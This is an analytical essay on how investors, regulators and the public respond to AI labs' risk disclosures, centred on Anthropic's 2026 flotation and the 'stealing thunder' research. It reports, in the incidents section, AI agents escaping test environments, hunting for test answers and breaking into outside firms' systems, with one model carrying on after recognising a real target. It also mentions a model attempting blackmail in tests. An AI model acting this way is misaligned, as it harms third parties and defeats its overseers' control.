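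The first-day jump is even weaker evidence of how investors treated the risks. The warnings were already weeks old, and Anthropic and its banks had set the price below what other people were willing to pay, as sellers in a first offering often do. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reported that about half of the institutional accounts got no shares. Those who got shares at $83, including private individuals, had gained about $13.9 billion on paper by the close.

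### What the buyers said they were buying

Investors who explained their interest in Anthropic talked about its technology. Peter Singlehurst of the fund manager Baillie Gifford, which invested about $1.5 billion in the company before the flotation, told Reuters that most of the value in AI would go to whoever is at the frontier. He thought Anthropic had arguably the best chance of staying there. A warning about a dangerous model might strengthen that belief, as might good benchmark scores, but Singlehurst didn't mention either.

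When asked about models going rogue in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, treated this as an operational risk that grows as models get more access to real systems. The costs to investors could come from lawsuits, tighter regulation, security spending, slower releases or lost trust. He also called safety central to Anthropic's brand, but wanted the S-1 to show whether stronger safeguards would limit how the company makes money from its best models. An analyst who reasons this way would lower a company's valuation for each danger it disclosed, and perhaps raise it somewhat for good management.

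Buyers also accepted unusual limits on their power to object. According to the S-1, a single share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally choose most of the directors. Public shareholders can't force Anthropic to release a model that its managers think unsafe. Letting a trust choose directors looks like a bigger sacrifice than publishing a paragraph about extinction, but founders who keep control aren't sacrificing anything, and Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and staff together can overrule the trust.

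### The law of risk factors

AI labs' public warnings about their models are usually voluntary, but a company that sells shares has much less choice about disclosing risks. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, requires it to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. Roughly, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

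Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or omitted a material fact that it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Damages are based on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price, excluding any part of the fall that the defendants can show had other causes. With 980 million shares sold, each dollar of the remaining fall could cost up to $980 million.

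Directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too. The Irish Times put the banks' total fees at $550 million, about 0.7 per cent of the money raised in the public offering. The banks had no good reason to risk a lawsuit by playing down the risks in the prospectus.

Anthropic also lacked a protection that listed companies have. A 1995 law created a "safe harbour" that shields them from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they accompanied those forecasts with meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so a company going public has to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which clear warnings can stop an optimistic statement from being misleading. In 1993, a federal appeals court used this doctrine to dismiss claims by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, because the prospectus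 had spelled out the specific ways the casino might fail to repay them. The court said that vague boilerplate would not have been enough.

Specific warnings are an imperfect sign of candour because they also protect a company best in court. Anthropic told investors, according to CBS News, that new models might arrive so quickly that it lacked time to evaluate and safeguard them, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Both warnings are more informative than a general statement that technology is unpredictable, but a lawyer concerned only with limiting liability would include them too.

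A company can even be sued for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 another appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent, over reports that described security failures as a future risk after Google had already found one in its social network. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had publicly disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Its lawyers would have wanted the S-1 to address such behaviour, whatever the company thought about openness.

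The earlier warnings were voluntary, but they also made some mention of extinction almost unavoidable in the prospectus. Amodei had told the public that there was a 25 per cent chance of AI going really badly. Even if he privately thought such talk was nonsense, a prospectus that ignored it would have made readers wonder what else had been left out.

In Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, said that once the SEC has signed off on Anthropic's disclosures, they limit the company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. They don't protect it from lawsuits by people harmed by its products. The cover of the S-1 also states that no regulator, including the SEC, has judged the filing's accuracy or adequacy.

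A sincere company and a cynical one would both include the warning, so it doesn't help investors tell them apart. The warning's length is little help either. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

### Alarming or played down

Most journalists who read Anthropic's SEC filing found it startling. ABC News put the number of pages about risk in its headline, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, Anthropic made a remarkable effort to warn investors that it would be "playing with fire" and that the future of humanity was at stake.

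Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most failures to control AI as ordinary technical problems. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

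The two sides were comparing the S-1 with different things. Any mention of catastrophe is extraordinary in a software company's prospectus, but the S-1 is mild compared with Amodei's own statements. In September he had written that within six to twelve months AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (The Straits Times, *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*, 2026). Anthropic is much more guarded in the S-1 passage that the Los Angeles Times quotes, warning that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society "if not developed and deployed responsibly". That condition implies that a responsible developer, as Anthropic presents itself, can avoid the catastrophe.

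Mowshowitz's reading, that Anthropic toned down the danger in its prospectus, counts against the theory that labs frighten people to impress investors. A prospectus is the document investors have most reason to read, and overstating a danger in it carries far less legal risk than understating one. If Anthropic had believed that fear would raise its share price, it would have had good reason to stress the danger there. Toning it down suggests that the company expected alarm to put buyers off, or at least not to help. It also suggests that Anthropic was less candid with investors than with the readers of Amodei's essays. The evidence is thin, though, because it depends largely on one reader's sense of tone.

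### Why the usual test fails

Economists measure how news affects a company's value with an event study. They take the share's return on the day of the news and subtract the return that the market's movement would predict. What is left is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 per cent, and α is its average daily drift. Researchers estimate both from the months before the news. Suppose that a share has a β of 1.5 and no drift, and that the market falls by 2 per cent. The formula predicts a fall of 3 per cent. If the share falls by 5 per cent instead, the abnormal return is −2 per cent. Researchers then average the result over many similar events so that unrelated news tends to cancel out.

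Anthropic's second day on the stock market shows why the estimate of β matters. Its shares fell by 9 per cent while the Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.3 per cent, according to Weinberg's *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*. If β is 1, the abnormal return was −3.7 per cent, which would be bad news about Anthropic in particular. The abnormal return was almost zero if β is 1.7, because a fall of about 9 per cent is then what the market's decline would predict. One earlier day of trading is too little data to estimate β.

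Private AI labs have no daily share price. Investors value them only when they raise money or arrange a share sale, which may be months apart. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that its model had attempted blackmail in tests, between funding rounds in March and September. Estado de Minas' *Empresa de IA Anthropic triplica seu valor de mercado* (2025) reported that the company's valuation tripled between the two rounds, to $183 billion. None of that increase can be attributed to the disclosure, because Anthropic had also released better models and sold far more of them.

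Even with a daily share price, researchers would struggle to isolate investors' reaction to disclosed risk, because labs usually publish a system card on the day they release the model. A rise in the price could reflect the model's abilities, the tests described in the card, or both. To separate the two effects, researchers would need disclosures made without a product release, such as an incident report or a late test result.

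There are few risk disclosures to study, and AI shares are volatile. If Anthropic's abnormal return typically varied by 4 percentage points a day for unrelated reasons, the average over ten disclosures would be uncertain by about 1.3 points. An effect of 1 per cent, worth more than $10 billion at the first day's prices, could not be reliably distinguished from that unrelated variation. Cutting the uncertainty to half a point would take 64 disclosures.

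Before the listing, people could bet on what Anthropic would be worth, so prediction markets offer a partial substitute for a share price in those months. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that the third-quarter revenue figure had lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4 per cent. Researchers could examine the same markets around the leak of the draft and other disclosures, though prices in a market with few traders might reflect those traders' views more than the views of the funds that bought most of the shares.

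### The nearest studies

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, studied the related question of whether investors demand a higher return for holding listed shares that are sensitive to news about AI's dangers. Shen used software to find recurring topics in 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025, and built daily measures of four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each measure.

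Only the misinformation measure was reliably linked to share returns. Shares that moved most closely with it earned 0.49 to 0.57 per cent a month more than those that moved least, after standard adjustments, or roughly 6 to 7 per cent a year. But the measure peaked mainly on news about policy, such as the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary safety commitments by technology firms, so Shen interprets it as a sign of how clear the rules on AI are. On this interpretation, investors want higher returns for holding companies that do badly when the rules are uncertain.

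Shen found no reliable result for malicious use, which is the subject of many labs' warnings. Shen also did not test the separate category of failures of the AI itself, such as deception and loss of control, because the articles produced no usable measure of it. The study covers news about the whole economy, so it can't show what happens when a company reports a danger in its own product.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranked listed companies by how closely their shares followed weekly growth in AI use, measured with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. In the five days around a release by a frontier lab, the most exposed companies' shares beat the least exposed by 1.7 per cent. Adjusting for other influences reduced the gap to 0.9 per cent, which is only weakly significant. Releases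 by other developers had smaller effects.

Investors in the most exposed companies tend to gain when a frontier lab releases a model, even though the lab often publishes a list of the model's dangers at the same time. Investors seem to give more weight to the new abilities than to the listed dangers. The study doesn't compare releases that had alarming system cards with releases that had less alarming ones. It also measures gains to other companies, not to the labs that released the models, because most of those labs were private or part of much larger firms.

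Wen and Guo studied Chinese companies that exaggerated their use of AI and found that their shares eventually fell. Long-term investors sold first, then analysts lowered their ratings and ordinary shareholders followed, all within 180 days of the quarterly results. If danger warnings affect investors as inflated product claims do, Anthropic's shares should do unusually well for some months after a warning and then lose the gain. If the warnings were accurate, there would be no inflated gain to reverse, whether or not they had also been good publicity.

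### Labs with weaker safety reputations

Another approach is to compare Anthropic with its rivals. If investors pay extra for a reputation for safety, they should value Anthropic more highly, relative to its sales, than a lab with a weaker reputation.

| Lab | Valuation, September 2025 | Valuation, autumn 2026 | Annualised revenue, autumn 2026 | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
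| Anthropic | $183bn | $1.5tn, fully diluted | $81bn | 19 |
| OpenAI | About $500bn, in talks on a share sale | $1.25tn, target before new money | $50bn | 25 |
| xAI | $170bn–$200bn, sought by its owner | Part of SpaceX | – | – |

The last column shows no sign of a premium for safety, and OpenAI's ratio is the higher one. But the figures are too rough to show that investors prefer the less careful lab. OpenAI's valuation is a target, and The Paypers reports that the company expected its revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, which would lower its ratio to 18. Rolfes notes that Anthropic counts revenue from its cloud partnerships before deducting the partners' share. If that share were 20 per cent of Anthropic's total sales, its ratio would rise to 23.

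In September 2025, Elon Musk was seeking a valuation for xAI close to Anthropic's, although xAI has a much weaker reputation for safety. That was only an asking price, and xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so its value is hard to separate from that of SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. Still, investors have put very large sums into labs with very different attitudes to risk.

Sales growth could explain the rise in Anthropic's valuation without a premium for safety. Realtid's *Investerare prutar på Anthropic* put the company's value at about $18.4 billion in the spring of 2024, and the flotation valued it at about 80 times as much. But after the summer of 2025, revenue grew faster than the valuation. The September 2025 round valued the company at about 37 times the $5 billion of annualised revenue it had reported that year, twice the ratio at the flotation. A safety premium could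 still be hidden in these numbers, because investors usually pay less per dollar of sales as a company gets bigger. A good reputation may also have helped sales.

### The call to slow down

Some of Anthropic's backers thought its warnings were bad for business. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, describes a private meeting with investors and advisers earlier in 2026. A board member proposed a campaign to publicise the good AI could do in areas such as drug discovery. Amodei immediately refused, saying that this time the question was more existential. During the 2026 football World Cup, Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. One investor described Amodei as more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

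On Saturday 12 September, with the flotation approaching, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. When markets opened on Monday, AI shares fell around the world. The Straits Times reported that an index of American chip makers dropped 6 per cent and that SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2 per cent during the day.

Other news came out over the same few days, which makes it hard to tell whether investors were punishing candour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that weekend that his company would not go public in 2026, which was bad news for SoftBank regardless of what Amodei wrote. Investors were already worried about how much AI companies were borrowing, and Mint's *US market crash* notes that they also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

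International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* reported that shares in the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose in early trading. If higher interest rates or a general fear of AI had caused the fall in tech shares, these should have fallen too. A slower AI race would help software companies, because AI agents threaten to replace some of what they sell, but it would reduce orders for chip makers. So at least some investors probably took Amodei at his word and worked out who would gain and who would lose. The losses fell mainly on suppliers, and they don't measure what investors thought of Anthropic, which had no share price yet.

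Anthropic's own investors were calmer, at least in public. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, which had co-led the company's latest private round, wrote on social media that "the market knows how to price risk". Two months later he said his firm had asked for $5 billion of shares in the flotation, the largest request the firm had ever made. Gerstner already owned a stake and so had good reason to reassure others, but a request of that size is stronger evidence of his confidence than the post.

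Hindustan Times argued that nothing Amodei proposed would seriously damage Anthropic's sales, since its existing models were already good enough for most business customers. That is one reason investors might not have minded his call for a slowdown. A general slowdown might even help Anthropic by holding back the makers of cheap open models. Amodei was asking everyone to slow down together, and Mowshowitz found in the S-1 that Anthropic did not intend to slow down alone. Because the call put little of Anthropic's business at risk, it is weak evidence that the company was willing to make sacrifices. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's flotation is also weak evidence of sacrifice, because the company had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

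Amodei went further at the opening of trading on 19 November, promising to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after the sale and had indicated that it probably would not need to sell more shares for the foreseeable future. A fall in the share price would therefore hurt it more through the effect on its staff, many of whom hold shares, than through lost funding. If Anthropic delays a model and gives safety as the reason, shareholders can now respond the same day. Their response would be a much clearer test of how investors treat disclosed risk than the flotation was, provided the company doesn't publish quarterly results on the same day.

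## Reporting incidents before others reveal them

Once a model has done harm outside the lab, the victim, a journalist or an employee may reveal it if the lab does not. Research on crisis communication suggests that an organisation comes off better when it reveals its own failure first, a tactic known as "stealing thunder". Trial lawyers do the same when they admit a weakness in their case before the other side can raise it.

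### What the experiments found

Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen tested the tactic for organisations in a 2005 experiment. Participants found a company more credible when it disclosed a crisis itself than when someone else did, and those who found it more credible also thought the crisis was less severe.

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2025) examines what a confession should contain. In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about Brian Wallace, a politician who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. Some students learned this from an oversight committee and the rest from Wallace. In some versions he also explained why he was coming forward, how his team had found the donation, or both. Every version mentioned that he had returned the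 money.

| Who revealed the donation | Trustworthiness (1–9) | Credibility (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| The committee | 3.76 | 4.34 |
| Wallace | 4.75 | 4.90 |
| Wallace, explaining why he came forward | 5.63 | 5.75 |
| Wallace, explaining how his team found it | 5.73 | 5.66 |
| Wallace, explaining both | 5.58 | 5.69 |

Wallace's trustworthiness rating was about one point higher when he confessed first, but still just below the middle of the scale. His credibility rating rose by less, and that rise could have been due to chance. Explaining the confession raised his trustworthiness rating by almost another point, although the explanations contained no new facts about the donation. A lab could therefore gain trust by describing its investigation at length while adding little about what its model did.

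The researchers pooled this experiment with five others, some of which had not produced clear results on their own. Across the 1,573 students, speaking first improved both ratings, but the effect was small. Its correlation with trustworthiness was 0.13, so who broke the news accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in that rating. The students were also judging one man from one short text, whereas a lab's customers may read about an incident for weeks and also hear from the victim.

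### When the advantage disappears

Reporting a crisis first works less well when people suspect the company is doing it as a tactic. Sang Yeal Lee's *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that reporting first was effective when readers were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. Unlike Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, Lee found no effect on how severe people thought the crisis was.

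Kim and Lee (2022), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, collected comments from 286 South Koreans, some of whom dismissed corporate confessions as selfish because they distrusted all companies. In a separate experiment with 426 people, participants on average still judged companies that disclosed a problem first to be more ethical and were more willing to speak well of them, but the companies needed to follow up with good actions to get the full benefit. Critics have called frontier labs' warnings marketing since GPT-2, so these labs face an unusually suspicious audience.

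A company's reputation before the crisis may matter too. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018) describes an experiment with 273 Dutch participants. When both companies confessed, participants trusted a well-regarded company more than a badly regarded one and were more willing to buy from it. This does not prove that a good reputation makes confessing more effective, because participants may have preferred the well-regarded company anyway. The experiment also found that confessing first helped more when a product had caused harm than when the company had behaved immorally. A model that breaks into another company's systems during a test looks more like a faulty product, at least until people ask whether the lab was reckless.

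Confessions are also more credible when the wrongdoer would probably have got away with it, according to a 2018 study by Krylova and others that Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite. This makes it harder for a company to decide when to speak, because it earns the most credit for confessing the failures it could most easily have hidden.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented scenarios. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries and concluded that disclosing a crisis first may not work equally well everywhere. But real companies choose when to disclose, so those that do it first may differ from the others in ways that also affect how people judge them.

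### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

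OpenAI didn't know either. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask whether Hugging Face had been affected. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face again the next day, because it had found Hugging Face passwords or keys that needed cancelling. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

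The announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. In the worst case, Claude obtained several hundred rows of a company's data and carried on after recognising that the system was real.

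Anthropic named Irregular as the outside firm involved in the tests and encouraged other labs to check their records. Irregular was named again in August, when The Information reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company. One unnamed source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident. In September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, again during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

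| Incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | When the public knew | Who spoke first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | Outside review; Senate inquiry |
| Claude and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Wider search of test records; talks on an outside review |
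| Claude and a fourth organisation | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic | Notice to those affected |
| Muse Spark and one company | – | – | 5 August | The Information | Short statement from Meta |
| Gemini and three companies | May | – | September | The Wall Street Journal | Confirmation from Google |

OpenAI was also late in notifying Australia about an incident involving a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

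Anthropic is the only lab in the table that spoke before anyone else, but OpenAI published faster once it understood what had happened. OpenAI took one day, while Anthropic took three days to notify the victims and another three to publish. Both of Anthropic's disclosures were far slower when measured from the break-in itself, because it had missed the earliest incidents for months.

Anthropic called its review "proactive", but began it only after OpenAI's announcement. By the time it published, it had also contacted the affected organisations, any of which could have gone to the press. Still, it could have told only those organisations and hoped they would keep quiet, so publishing was a choice. Since the victims it reached had noticed nothing, the research suggests that people should find the disclosure unusually credible.

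The post closely follows the advice from the experiments. It explains in detail how Anthropic found the incidents, and it praises OpenAI before listing how Anthropic's own incidents differed. Anthropic said that its models had used an open connection, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, and that its newest model had stopped when it identified the target as real. These differences matter for safety, but listing reasons to think better of Anthropic than of its main rival also makes it easier for readers to see that the post is trying to persuade them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a spokesperson declined to name the hacked companies, so reporters could not easily ask the victims for their version.

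On 9 September Anthropic disclosed an incident that its search had also missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January. Financial News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Case of 'AI Hacking External Systems'* (2026) reported that nobody at Anthropic discovered this until August. By then, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the company was most worried about reckless behaviour by Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the July post. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure to give the models the right aims. The change of emphasis counts as evidence of Anthropic's candour, since it made the company's account less flattering. It also shows that a company that discloses incidents early may get its first account wrong.

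### Whether speaking first helped

Anthropic disclosed its incidents early but still got unflattering headlines. In *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, Chan (2026) wrote that Claude had hacked three companies and that two of them "didn't even notice". The cage was a poor metaphor, because Anthropic had said that Claude did not deliberately try to escape. Nolan (2026) presented Anthropic as the second major lab that month to admit that its technology had carried out real hacks, and called OpenAI its "bitter rival". Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have missed that Anthropic had found the incidents itself.

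The difference lies more in what reporters went on to investigate. Much of the later coverage of OpenAI was about what the company had failed to notice or say. Tom's Hardware focused on the ten days OpenAI took to identify its models as the attackers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared the victim's detailed account with OpenAI's brief update of 28 July. The update included a new, voluntary disclosure that OpenAI's models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, but it looked grudging because Hugging Face had already published so much more.

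On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period was too short to show whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack by acting on what it saw earlier, a question that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) raised. It also ended before the week in which OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. An outside review is more convincing than a company's own account, but this one was limited by the dates OpenAI chose.

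Reporters criticised Meta for saying too little. Huo (2026) called its statement brief and vague in NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. This fits the finding of *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin* that a company exposed by others must do more than supply objective information to protect its reputation, while a company that speaks first need not. But Meta's incident seems to have drawn much less attention than OpenAI's, so a short confirmation may have been enough if its managers wanted the story to go away quickly.

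The official inquiries provide little support for the idea that regulators are more lenient with companies that report their own incidents. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Speaking first did not keep Anthropic out of the investigation. But Axios reported that the FTC had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the order of the summer's disclosures cannot explain which companies the agency chose to investigate.

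Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry, opened in September, fits the theory better because it was specifically into OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach. A hearing in Australia also followed OpenAI's late notice about the Medicare portal. But Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. A senator would have had good reason to investigate that even if OpenAI had announced the attack immediately. Australian politicians would probably have had questions about Medicare too, however promptly OpenAI had told them.

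Customers did not obviously reward the lab that spoke first. All these disclosures came in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's growth slowed and OpenAI did well. The quality of their latest models is a more likely explanation than anything they said about hacking. Hugging Face had the most cause for complaint of any customer or partner, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and the two companies then investigated the attack together.

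A handful of cases that differ so much in severity cannot isolate the effect of timing. If coverage of incidents varied as much as the students' ratings of Brian Wallace, reliably detecting an effect of the same size would take about 460 independent incidents. The comparison would also have to adjust for severity, because victims are more likely to notice a large attack than a small one. Labs would therefore reveal mostly minor incidents, while victims would reveal mostly major ones, and labs that spoke first would get milder treatment even if nobody gave them credit for it.

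A fairer comparison would match incidents that did similar damage, such as Anthropic's and Google's, which each involved three organisations and a test run with Irregular. Anthropic reported its own incident, while Google confirmed a newspaper's report of its incident about two months later. Researchers could count the articles that accused each company of hiding something, and check whether customers or regulators asked for different assurances. They would also need to establish when Google learned of the hacks. Finding out only in September would explain its silence over the summer, but if it had known since May, it said nothing even after Anthropic urged other labs to look for similar incidents.

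### Warning investors before an incident

Companies can also disclose a danger before anything has gone wrong. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked how often they had done so in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The researchers collected reports of 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm. In 1,901 of these, a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous false information, for instance, they looked for an earlier warning about false or misleading output.

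| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 44.8 per cent of the incidents. When they had not, they added the risk to their next filing in only 9 per cent of cases. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent, in their filings as events that had happened.

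The last figure may make companies look more secretive than they are. It covers reports to the SEC, so an announcement like Anthropic's in July would not count if it appeared only on the company's website. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was filing regular reports during the period it covers. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Google's parent, Alphabet. But the researchers accepted very general warnings. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole, so the share of incidents that companies had usefully warned about is probably well below 44.8 per cent.

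The companies' choice of risks suggests that they write these warnings mainly with their own losses in mind, as the law encourages. Their filings covered 67 per cent of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but only 2 per cent of those involving harm to society, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93 per cent of its incidents, compared with 41 per cent for Meta. Many of Tesla's incidents were accidents that involved driver-assistance features and could lead to lawsuits.

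Warnings have become much more common. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. That may reflect better disclosure, or lawyers routinely adding a paragraph about AI to filings. Similarly, after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn about hacking whether or not they were especially exposed to it, and their warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

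A general warning may still be useful to the company. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others finding that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the danger in advance, or companies may be best at predicting the least important incidents. If the first explanation is right, the 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus could reduce the fall in its share price if Claude breaks into computers again.

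## Whether disclosure holds off government action or invites it

A lab that publicises a danger in its product and announces its own remedy might persuade politicians that they don't need to pass a law. Economists call this pre-emption by self-regulation. The same disclosure might instead persuade politicians that the product is too dangerous to leave to its maker, and governments can take it off the market.

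### How voluntary action can prevent a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed the theory with pollution in mind. They adapted models of how an established company keeps a competitor out of its market. In their version, the public takes the competitor's place and "enters" by campaigning for a law, which takes money and effort. Firms deter the campaign by giving people part of what they want in advance.

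Suppose that a law would be worth 50 to campaigners and that winning it would cost them 30. If firms do nothing, the campaigners fight for the law and end up 20 better off. If firms voluntarily deliver a benefit of *v*, the law would add only 50 − *v*, so the campaigners fight only if

50 − *v* > 30, which means *v* < 20.

Firms that deliver slightly more than 20 therefore prevent the law. If the law would have cost them 40 and the voluntary measures cost 12, they save 28. The campaigners also do slightly better, because they get slightly more than 20 without having to fight for the law.

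The public gets a worse deal when laws are harder to win.

| Campaigners' cost of winning a law worth 50 | Voluntary benefit that prevents it |
|---|---|
| 10 | More than 40 |
| 30 | More than 20 |
| 45 | More than 5 |
| More than 50 | None |

An industry has little need to offer anything when the legislature is deadlocked. Maxwell and colleagues tested this part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases where membership increased. But people who join conservation groups may also boycott a polluter or complain to newspapers, so the firms may have been worried about more than new laws. The result also doesn't show that the cuts prevented any laws.

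*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds boycotts to the theory. When no regulator is active, firms self-regulate to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts firms. When a regulator is active, firms self-regulate to avoid government rules, and they can benefit. The paper also finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Delay is a bigger drawback for AI than for most industries because a new model can make a safeguard obsolete within months.

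### Whether people accept the offer

The theory assumes that people who see companies improving will lose interest in a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this with experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The bird conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. The research covered six environmental issues, according to a later article, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*.

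Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less keen on much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The result for activists is the most surprising, since they care most about the issue and might be expected to want more. The result for officials matters most in practice because they help to write and enforce the rules. However, these were answers to researchers, and an official who says a law seems less urgent may still support it once voters complain.

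Malhotra explained the strategy in an article for his business school, Stanford GSB (2019). Firms try to show citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving a problem themselves, so that costly regulation seems unnecessary. He offered this partly as an alternative to the idea that responsible companies win customers, because some evidence suggests that consumers care more about price. If he is right, a reputation for safety could help Anthropic even if it attracts few Claude subscribers.

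### Why a danger warning is different

A company that joins an environmental programme offers to reduce a problem people already know about, whereas an AI company that publishes a dangerous finding may be telling them about the problem for the first time. The warning can make a law seem more valuable. It can also make the law easier to pass, because campaigners can cite the company's own words in support of it.

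Suppose a warning raises the law's value to campaigners in the earlier example from 50 to 65 and lowers the cost of winning it from 30 to 20. The campaigners now fight unless the lab voluntarily delivers more than 45, compared with 20 before the warning. Disclosure can therefore prevent a law only if the lab also offers safeguards that reassure people more than the warning alarmed them. If people were already alarmed, the warning changes little and most of the effect comes from the safeguards.

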